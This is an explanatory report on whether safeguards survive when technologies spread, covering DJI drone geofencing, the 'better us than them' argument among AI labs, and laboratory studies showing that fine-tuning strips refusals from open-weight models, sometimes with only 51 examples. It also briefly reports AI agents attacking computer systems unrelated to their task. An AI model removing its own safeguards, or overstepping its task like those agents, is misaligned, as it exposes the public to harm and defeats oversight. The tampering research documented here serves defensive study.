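# Do Safeguards Survive When a Technology Spreads? Evidence from AI Models, Drones, Spyware and Nuclear Exports

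## What safeguards are and how a spreading technology loses them

A safeguard is any feature, rule or control meant to stop people from doing harm with a capability. Companies and governments often defend a dangerous technology by pointing to its safeguards. AI companies train their models to decline requests for help with weapons, air forces apply targeting rules to drone strikes, and spyware firms say they license their products only to agencies that investigate serious crime. The people who first hold a technology have usually chosen these limits, or at least agreed to them. The question is whether the limits still work when the technology reaches later users, who often have done neither.

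Diffusion is the spread of a capability to new holders, whether by sale, copying, theft or independent development. A follower is an actor who obtains the capability after its first developer, and the lag is the time between the capability's first appearance and when followers obtain it. A safeguard survives diffusion if it still prevents harm after the capability has passed to a new holder. It can also survive in part, for example by stopping nearly every careless user but no determined ones. For some technologies, stopping careless users is most of what the safeguard was needed to do.

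### Three kinds of safeguard and three ways to lose them

A built-in safeguard is part of the product, such as the refusals trained into an AI model or the altitude limit in a drone's software. A supplier-held safeguard works only while the supplier keeps some control, through access on its own servers, a licence, updates or the power to cut off a customer. A user-held safeguard depends on the user's own rules, training and oversight, as when an army requires a lawyer's approval before a strike or a police force needs a warrant before it opens a phone.

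Built-in safeguards come with every copy of a product, but whoever holds a copy may try to remove them. Supplier-held safeguards work only where the supplier still has control. User-held safeguards hardly spread at all, since a government that buys a drone does not also get the seller's lawyers and courts.

Safeguards disappear in three ways. A new holder may remove them, a later developer may build the same capability without them, or the supplier or user may drop them because their drawbacks seem to outweigh their benefits. Removal gets most of the attention, perhaps because it involves hacking. A decision to drop safeguards is easier to overlook, since nobody breaks anything and the change may arrive as a routine software update.

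### DJI's no-fly zones

Small drones made by the Chinese company DJI have been through nearly all of this. DJI dominates the market, and *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023) puts its 2021 share of the consumer segment at 94 per cent. In 2013 DJI introduced geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted airspace, though no law required it. DJI (2025) has described geofencing as a voluntary feature, introduced when formal rules for drones were sparse and intended to keep operators from "unintentionally flying in restricted airspace".

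The drone's GPS receiver supplies its position, and the software compares that position with a map of no-fly zones around places such as airports, prisons and power plants (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*). The drone would not take off inside a zone, and it slowed and hovered at the edge of one. If it somehow got in, it landed itself while the pilot could steer only sideways. This account of the drone's behaviour comes from a DJI description that *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights over Airports* reproduced. The article was published by Hunterbrook Media, a news outlet with an affiliated investment firm.

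DJI tightened its geofencing after a small drone crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015. It announced a no-fly zone with a 15.5-mile radius around downtown Washington and others around more than 10,000 airports. It called the update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) noted that most owners could decline it and lose only later features. That November, DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires, and let verified users unlock some zones with a phone number and a credit card. Geofencing was therefore never purely a built-in safeguard, because the drone enforced the limits but DJI controlled the map and could grant exceptions.

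A bill by Senator Chuck Schumer to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer Leswing interviewed, thought voluntary geofencing might help the industry hold off harsher legislation. Whatever its motive, DJI had adopted the safeguard voluntarily and could withdraw it whenever it liked.

#### Owners and armies remove the limits

By 2017 drone owners could buy modifications that removed the limits. Vice reported on a seller called Coptersafe whose modifications opened even the absolute no-fly zones that DJI's own system would not unlock, such as the air directly over a runway. One early version cost $200, according to DroneLife, and hobbyists soon formed groups to share their own versions. *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo* (Murison, 2017) reported that DJI responded with new software. This supplier-held safeguard reinforced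 the built-in one, but only on drones whose owners installed the update.

In a later, more systematic academic study, Schiller and colleagues tested three DJI models and reproduced their results on a fourth, the newer Mavic 3. They found 16 vulnerabilities, some of which gave an attacker the privileged access to the drone's software needed to disable many of its protections. Ruhr University Bochum's plain-language summary, *Security Vulnerabilities Detected in Drones Made by DJI*, adds that an attacker could override the flight restrictions around airports and prisons. The team told DJI before publishing, and DJI fixed the flaws. Such research shows that safeguards can be removed, but not how many people remove them.

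The available figures on how many drones have lost their safeguards come from the war in Ukraine, and they are poor. In the summer of 2023, a Russian volunteer group released altered software, called "1001", for the DJI Mavic 3. According to an account from Tufts University, it removed the no-fly zones and height limits and switched off DroneID, the signal that reports the positions of a DJI drone and its pilot. The group later claimed to have converted about 200,000 drones, according to The Record. When the claim stood at 90,000, DroneXL (2024) reported that experts including Samuel Bendett doubted it and that nobody could check it independently. Even if the 200,000 figure is ten times too high, the group would have converted 20,000 drones.

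Supplier-held control failed there as well. DJI had stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine, but both sides kept getting its drones through third parties. The Russian group had a supplier's control of its own, because the conversion depended on special terminals. When a cyberattack disabled the terminals, users could not convert more drones.

The remaining route for followers, building without the safeguard, seems to have mattered less in this market because one company sells nearly all the consumer drones, so its choices count for far more than its rivals'. Followers were free to leave the safeguard out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Hunterbrook Media that it does not require geofencing from manufacturers, and in 2015 Leswing found smaller firms, including Hexo, that praised the idea but had not fully put it into their products.

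#### DJI gives the limits up

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced hard flight limits with warnings in most of its drones in the United States. The old restricted zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not stop the drone. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several European Union countries in January 2024.

Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, defended the change by saying that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor". He compared drones with light aircraft, which do not prevent their pilots from entering closed airspace either. According to DroneXL's (2025) summary of the interview, about half of the urban area of the United States lies in controlled airspace, so a roof inspection could need approval from the FAA and then from DJI, which employed staff around the clock to process requests. The approval process also delayed rescue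 teams. DJI separately pointed out that regulators had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade, and it denied any political motive.

The burden on legitimate users was probably real, although DJI had no documented case in which a delay had cost a life. Bad actors can get round geofencing, as the trade in modified drones shows, but this is a weaker argument against it than it sounds. DJI said it introduced geofencing to prevent unintentional flights, and it can still stop careless or uninformed operators. DJI also called the system an educational tool and said that the warnings would continue that work. However, researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University compared drone flights with geofencing zones in 2018 and found, as AVweb reported, that the zones did little to deter operators "unless they impose operational restrictions". Zones that only produced a warning, or that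 an operator could easily override, did not seem to deter many people, so if that finding still holds, DJI kept the least effective part of the system.

Welsh's predecessor Brendan Schulman objected publicly. Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* quoted him as saying there was "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety.

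#### Remote ID, the legal substitute

DJI pointed to Remote ID as the replacement for geofencing. Remote ID, usually compared to a licence plate, is a legal requirement that a drone in flight broadcast its identity and location to anyone nearby with a receiver. The FAA began full enforcement on 16 March 2024 and warned operators that they could face fines or lose their pilot certificates (FAA, 2024).

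Geofencing acted before a drone entered a restricted zone, whereas Remote ID helps someone find the pilot, if that person has a receiver and knows how to use the signal. Seven months before DJI's change, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Drones* (2024) that the police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA documented a working interface for registration data in January 2026 and had briefed state and local police by that spring, though GAO still listed a related application from the Department of Homeland Security as unfinished. FAA (2026) also announced fines and licence suspensions from 2025 for flights near sporting events, emergencies and restricted airspace. But much of the equipment for enforcing Remote ID came after geofencing had gone.

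A collision in Los Angeles exposed gaps in both systems. On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, a DJI Mini struck a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire. Geofencing and a temporary flight restriction were both in force, but a drone receives a temporary zone only if the pilot's equipment is online before the flight. Remote ID would not necessarily have helped either, because the drone weighed under 250 grams, a class that IDGA's *DJI Removes Key Flight Restriction Solution in US* describes as exempt.

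#### Did incidents rise afterwards?

No published study appears to compare incidents before and after the change in a way that isolates its effect. DJI said that Europe had shown "no evidence of increased risk", but gave no figures. The closest thing to a baseline is *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), from ASSURE, a university research programme that works for the FAA. Its team used Remote ID receivers in Indiana and Florida to record drone flights between November 2023 and November 2024, when American geofencing still had its hard limits. Compliance was already patchy, with more than a fifth of the activity above the general ceiling of 400 feet. In controlled airspace, the team could match 53 per cent of flights around Daytona Beach and 32 per cent around Terre Haute to an automated authorisation, though some of the others may have had another kind of permission.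 The team predicted that incursions would increase without geofencing, but said the effect was unknown because its data ended before the change. Another year of recordings from the same receivers would have allowed a before-and-after comparison.

The FAA's count of drone sightings near airports does cover the periods before and after the hard limits ended. The Debrief's *We are Going to Have a Catastrophic Event* (2025) gives 327 reports for the first quarter of 2024 and 411 for the first quarter of 2025. This rise of about a quarter coincides almost exactly with the end of the limits, but it also follows a winter when "mystery drones" over New Jersey had many Americans watching the sky. The rise had disappeared a year later, when Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) reports 320 sightings for the first quarter. The doubling in that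 headline is mostly seasonal, since the second quarter of 2026 brought 601 reports, compared with 617 in the same months of 2025.

These figures are at best very weak evidence that giving up geofencing did no great damage, and a moderate effect in either direction could easily go undetected in them. The reports come from pilots, citizens and police, and many are never confirmed. For example, after a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised one. Sightings also seldom identify the make of the drone. The change was gradual, since each operator had to connect the app and accept the update. The fleet is also changing for unrelated reasons. American regulators stopped authorising new foreign-made models in December 2025, as UC ANR explains, although existing DJI models remain on sale.

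### How AI models carry their safeguards

An AI model of the sort behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these weights, often many billions of them, until the outputs are good. After its first training on a mass of text, a language model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for poison. Developers therefore add refusal training, in which they give the model many examples of harmful requests with replies that decline them, and adjust the weights until such replies become likely. The result is a built-in safeguard, but it is a tendency spread through the same weights that hold everything else the model can do, rather than a separate component.

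Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it for a particular job such as answering a bank's customers. It costs far less than the original training. Because it changes the same weights, it can also weaken the model's refusals, whether or not anyone intends it to. Laboratory tests have measured how readily this happens.

Which safeguards stay with an AI model depends on how its developer releases it. A hosted model's weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can filter the text users send and receive, watch for misuse, change the model quickly and close accounts. These are all supplier-held safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its refusals come with the download, but the developer's filters and account controls do not. Tampering means altering a model's weights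 or internal workings so that its safeguards stop operating.

DJI kept enough control over the drones it had sold to repair the flaws that the Bochum researchers found. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it. AI models can also lose safeguards in the other ways. A later developer can train its own model without refusals, and the developer of a hosted model can relax its filters when customers complain, as drone pilots complained about unlocking requests.

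### Three safety arguments for going ahead

People who justify developing or selling dangerous technology on safety grounds tend to rely on one of three arguments. The first is that the technology is more humane than what it replaces. Supporters of armed drones, for example, compare a small guided missile, fired after hours of watching, with older and cruder bombing. How much of this benefit spreads with the technology depends on how much comes from the weapon and how much from its user. Every later owner gets the missile's accuracy, but may not have the first user's patience or strict rules.

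Others argue that a responsible supplier can control how its product is used by choosing customers, setting conditions and cutting off those who break them. This is the usual defence of licensed spyware, and a similar argument supports hosting AI models. It holds only if supplier-held safeguards work. DJI's refusal to sell to two countries at war is a discouraging example because other buyers could resell its drones there, although an account on a company's server is harder to resell.

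The remaining argument is that others will build the technology anyway, so careful developers should get there first. Unlike the other two, this argument could be right even if every safeguard eventually fails, because a careful first developer might still delay the harm or give others time to prepare. It has to be judged against what would have happened if someone less careful had led. That also makes it a convenient argument, because nobody can observe what would have happened.

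### What a fair test needs

Judging any of these arguments requires a baseline of how much harm occurred before the capability spread, or while the safeguard was still in force. It also requires a measure of harm itself, because altered drones and missing refusals are evidence that a safeguard is gone, not that anyone has been hurt. Finally, it requires an estimate of counterfactual supply, meaning what followers would have obtained, and when, if the first developer or seller had held back. Without that estimate, we can't tell whether the developer or seller caused a rise in harm after the technology spread or whether it would have happened anyway.

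The ASSURE flight data give the DJI case a partial baseline, but its measure of harm is a count of sightings, many of them unconfirmed. There is almost no evidence about what drones would have been available without DJI. The "1001" software is a very clear case of built-in limits failing, but the harm caused by DJI's decision to make cheap, capable drones depends on what the two armies would have flown instead and how soon they could have had it in large numbers.

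## Theory: when careful development lowers harm even if safeguards are lost

A careful developer that reaches a dangerous capability first has some time before others do. In AI, how much time depends largely on how fast the capability becomes affordable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives a simple account of how that happens.

### Why leaders meet a danger first

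Developers train AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the computation, or "compute", is expensive. Each generation of chips does more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less of it to get the same result. Pilz and colleagues combine these trends into compute efficiency, the performance that a given sum spent on training buys. In the longer 2023 version of their paper, they write performance as *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent, *f*ₕ(*i*) is the computation it buys and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Both functions rise over time, so the same money buys a better model each year.

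The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that everyone who keeps spending the same amount, including the largest spender, gets a better model. The largest spender therefore acquires a new capability first, and has moved further ahead by the time a small company acquires it.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent at least $4.6 million on computation to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. If costs always fell at that rate and nothing else mattered, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's model after two years, one with a hundredth after four years, and one with a thousandth after six. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the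 "critical period", because it is when governments and developers can prepare.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each actor spends a constant amount, that everyone benefits equally from gains in efficiency, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. The paper also discusses what happens without these assumptions. In reality, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries secret, both of which lengthen their lead. But followers can also use models they did not train. Publishing a model's weights gives away the capability immediately and permanently, and industrial espionage can shorten the lead too.

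The account also treats compute as the main source of capability, which may not hold for some of the worst dangers. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, needed about a thousandth of the compute that GPT-3 did, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

Actual lags can be far shorter than the budget arithmetic implies. *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025), by a former leader of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it. Adler adds that OpenAI may have had the model some months earlier, so the true lag is uncertain.

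A leader can also waste its lead by failing to notice the danger. Without rigorous tests, a developer may learn what its model can do only after the public has it. Even a leader that notices the danger may have few defences against it. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and developers can use their strongest models to detect cyberattacks by weaker ones, but some capabilities favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one protein model, for which even a much better model might not easily find a cure. The lead also shrinks when a technology reaches a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement has little practical use, because followers keep catching up.

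Pilz and colleagues take falling costs as given, so their account cannot show whether the leader speeds up its followers. It might do so by publishing its methods, for example, or by showing investors that the technology is profitable. Much of the dispute over careful development is about how much the leader speeds them up.

### How much preparation makes up for a faster arrival

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, and it is not from Pilz and colleagues. Suppose that without a careful developer, actors who use no safeguards would hold a dangerous capability for *N* years before some fixed date, such as the arrival of a lasting defence. They do one unit of harm a year, so the total is *N*. A careful developer speeds up the field, and these actors now get the capability *a* years sooner and hold it for *N* + *a* years. However, surviving safeguards prevent a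 share *s* of the harm, and preparation during the lag prevents a share *d* of what remains. The careful developer has increased the harm only if:

(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)(*N* + *a*) > *N*

Suppose *N* is five years, *a* is one year, and no safeguards survive, so *s* is zero. The total is then 6(1 − *d*), which equals the original 5 when *d* is one sixth. In this example, a developer who gives dangerous actors an extra year and whose safeguards all fail still lowers the harm if preparation prevents more than about 17 per cent of it.

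The table gives the share of harm that preparation must prevent to break even, with *N* still at five years.

| Capability arrives sooner by | No safeguards survive | Safeguards prevent 10% of harm | Safeguards prevent 25% | Safeguards prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% | none needed | none needed | none needed |
| 1 year | 17% | 7% | none needed | none needed |
| 2 years | 29% | 21% | 5% | none needed |
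| 5 years | 50% | 44% | 33% | none needed |

Even a leaky safeguard can therefore make up for a year's acceleration without any preparation, if it prevents a sixth of the harm. How much harm must be prevented also depends on how long the danger would have lasted anyway. To offset one extra year on top of twenty, preparation must prevent just under 5 per cent of the harm, but to offset one extra year on top of one, it must prevent 50 per cent. Someone who expects a good defence to arrive soon should therefore worry more about acceleration than someone who expects decades of exposure.

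The formula favours the careful developer in at least two ways. First, it treats *a* and *d* as independent, but a faster arrival also removes a year in which governments might have prepared anyway, so only preparation beyond that should count towards *d*. Second, it assumes that harm stays constant from year to year, but the access effect keeps adding new holders. If yearly harm grows in proportion to the time since followers first arrived, total harm grows with the square of that time. Moving from five years to six then raises the total from 25 to 36 units, and preparation has to prevent 31 per cent of the harm to offset the increase.

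The theory leaves out the technology's benefits entirely. If the technology arrives a year sooner, so do any medicines it helps to find. The theory also fits irreversible disasters badly, because safeguards that prevent half of all attempts do not necessarily halve the risk. If ten groups each have an even chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent. If safeguards halve each group's chance, it is still 94 per cent.

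The formula also leaves out any harm the careful developer does itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, admits that similar but less severe incidents have happened there. Any such harm belongs on the left-hand side of the inequality, and if it is large enough, no amount of preparation by others will make up for it.

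### "Better us than them"

Anthropic's reason for existing is essentially a claim about this comparison. In September 2026, Amodei argued that staying out of AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that rushing to build it would be reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic was founded to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

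Amodei calls the method a "race to the top", which he says does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe ...". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy. Amodei also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this works, it adds safeguards to rivals' products as well as Anthropic's own.

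Anthropic also makes a defensive version of the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Critics of American limits on drone exports similarly argue that restraint handed the sales to others.

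OpenAI puts more weight on having several strong developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. They also want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Having many developers may protect against one company dominating, but it probably also raises *a*.

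One objection is that the careful developer speeds up the race. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this seriously weakens the case for leading. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to lead the race to the top, and so induces its rivals to run both races. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so on this view they don't justify the faster race towards superintelligence. Amodei also says that the race to the top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, leading is justified only if the extra influence it brings is worth the extra acceleration.

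Others distrust the people making the argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing worsens the risks but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl signed in November 2026, charges that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". The Center for AI Safety, the research and advocacy group that published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also signed. Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it does not make the argument wrong.

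Another difficulty is that any developer can use the argument. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman presented staff with three proposals for developing AI safely, one of which involved a single dominant firm. *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, adds that Altman opposed that option but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to coordinate. Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right that some third developer is more reckless than either of them, but each feels it must move quickly partly because it is competing with the other.

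It is very hard to establish how much a careful developer speeds up development across the field. One more company may change little in a crowded field, but when only two or three firms are near the front, another close rival can push them to release products sooner. Launching a product three months early does not necessarily bring every later capability forward by three months, since much of the research would have continued anyway. An early launch may have a larger effect if it attracts investors who would otherwise have waited.

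Amodei replies to the critics mainly by pointing to Anthropic's record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers his exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed reasons to doubt the company, including computing deals worth $500 billion, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and listed safety choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were costly, though other considerations forced some of them. The two lists mostly concern different parts of the formula. Strict safeguards and delayed releases are evidence of care and may raise *s* and *d*, but they do not show how much Anthropic's spending and research have increased *a*. The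 net effect would therefore be unknown even if both lists were entirely accurate.

Adler objects that being first is not enough, because if the United States developed killer robots, China could still develop them shortly afterwards. This is a good objection to treating winning as the goal. It is weaker against a developer that uses its lead to prepare, because the calculation above already assumes that others will follow.

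The benefit then depends on whether developers use their lead. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His argument supports having careful people build strong models to study. It also implies that acceleration does more harm now than it used to, because it takes away time in which safety researchers could do useful work.

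### Why suppliers drop safeguards, and when buyers want them

Suppose two companies sell similar products, and a safeguard delays releases or turns away some legitimate customers. A company that drops the safeguard can win customers from a rival that keeps it, and avoids losing customers to a rival that has already dropped it. Each company therefore does better by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that everyone kept it. Adler describes a "competitive penalty" of this kind for AI companies that delay a release to test it more carefully, since a less cautious competitor may overtake them.

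Anthropic's own policy is a partial example. Until February 2026, the company promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It then rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and said it could not commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

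Competition had clearly weakened a promise Anthropic made about future safeguards. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company still commits, whatever its rivals do, to filters, access controls and security measures for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments now depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every close competitor has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when several companies are closely matched and one of them lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to drop safeguards is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

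Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite publicly, and even Mowshowitz, who criticised its substance in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited it with honesty. The MisAnthropic Statement's charge that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is therefore unfair to that rewrite, but it fits an earlier change better. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to cover. Adler complained that the company seemed to have lowered its commitments just in time to comply with them. Anthropic justified the change in the policy's published changelog by saying that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its refusals than by stealing it.

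Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that is ahead can do this more easily than one that is behind. The same day, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits, with safeguards required before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A shared rule removes the competitive disadvantage of slowing down if it binds every company. Karpf does not trust the industry to police itself, and Adler wants the law to require testing, perhaps with a minimum period before release.

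Amodei says that customers, like recruits, sometimes push rival companies to adopt good practices, but he gives no figures. Customers have the strongest reason to want safeguards when they would suffer the harm themselves. A bank wants its chatbot to refuse abusive requests because an offensive answer could drive customers away. A drone pilot who wants to film near a runway bears little of the risk to a passenger jet, and some pilots paid to have DJI's limits removed. Demand is therefore likely to be weakest for safeguards that protect strangers, including most safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. Even buyers who want safeguards may struggle to judge them, since some developers have released leading models without publishing any safety tests.

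Legal liability can give suppliers and buyers a reason to avoid harming strangers. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own. One reason is that a catastrophe could cost far more than a company can pay.

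## Laboratory tests of safeguards in open-weight AI models

The case for careful development depends partly on how much harm a safeguard still prevents once other people have the technology. Researchers can test part of this directly for open-weight AI models. They download a model, alter it as a new user might, and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

Tests of safeguards also have to measure whether the altered model still works. Anyone can stop a model refusing by damaging it badly enough, but a model that answers a question about weapons with nonsense is little help to an attacker. A safeguard's failure matters only if the altered model complies and keeps most of its ability.

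### Ordinary refusal training

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest of these tests. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters (weights). Six kinds trained the model further on harmful material. Two trained it on harmless material, as a business might when adapting a model to its needs, and one interfered with the model's internal workings while it ran.

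An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A separate exam tested the model's general knowledge and reasoning. Because a badly tuned attack can make a weak safeguard look strong, the team tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, then reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's exam score by no more than a tenth.

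None of the 21 models withstood tampering. Each model's worst result was above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before any tampering. An attacker would have had several effective methods to choose from, since the six that used harmful material averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Greater size did not help in a smaller trial, where Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 under a type of attack that took the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

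Without the cap on lost ability, the tests would exaggerate the danger by counting attacks that badly damage the model as successes. When the team ignored the cap and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's exam result from 59 to 18 per cent.

Harmless training also weakened refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of training, compared with 0.85 after the deliberate attacks. A company that adapts a model this way may not notice the change unless it repeats the safety tests.

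Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences, which helped little. The best result against deliberate attacks came from TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated tampering to make real tampering less effective. The worst attack on the TAR model scored 0.12 lower than the worst on the undefended one. But the TAR model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 18 per cent on an exam where the undefended model scored 45 per cent. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A defence called CRL kept the model's ability and worked better against accidents. It reduced the average score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26, but left the average after deliberate attacks at 0.85.

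Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. At best, one defence, Booster, cut the score of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength training, no version of either defence kept the score below 0.82. DJI's geofencing had the same weakness, since it could stop a careless pilot but not one who had paid for a modification.

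### The safety gap

A model that is willing to answer harmful requests can still give wrong answers, and StrongREJECT does not check whether a convincing reply would work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a model's willingness to answer with its knowledge of dangerous subjects. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

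Ideally, a test would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions and compare the replies with expert answers. The team knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. It used a simpler estimate:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice exam on related but mostly benign knowledge. Models rarely refuse its questions, so it can measure a model's knowledge even when the model still refuses dangerous requests.

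The team tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous biology questions. After the team removed the safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95 per cent. One of the removal methods needed only 51 training examples. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest.

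Since accuracy stays nearly constant, the gap is roughly accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. If compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent in both the smallest and the largest model, the gap is about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. The gap is wider for the larger model because it can answer more questions correctly, and only its refusals had kept those answers from the user.

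The intact models mostly scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer who tested only intact models would therefore see almost no difference between one with 1 billion parameters and one with 405 billion, although the larger is much more dangerous once its safeguards are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models without safeguards.

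The estimate has weaknesses. If models do worse on real weapons questions than on benign ones, multiplying the two rates overstates the danger. The study covers only two model families, neither of which had defences designed to survive tampering. Removing the safeguards by further training also lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, which multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal. This loss was smaller in larger models, and another method, which required no training, caused hardly any.

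### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A model's refusals are one general behavior applied to many subjects. To remove it, an attacker needs examples of a model complying, but these need not contain the information the attacker eventually wants. This is how 51 examples could change the replies to hundreds of questions on other subjects, since the answers were already in the weights.

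Examples cannot teach a model facts they do not contain, so someone who wants to restore a model's missing knowledge of a subject has to find material on that subject, usually a good deal of it.

This also helps explain the poor record of "unlearning" methods, which try to delete knowledge from a finished model. They tend to suppress the knowledge rather than erase it, and further training soon brings it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred training steps (rounds of adjusting the weights), or fewer, had consistently been enough to undo existing methods. The paper's alternative was to keep the knowledge out of the model in the first place.

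### Filtering the training data

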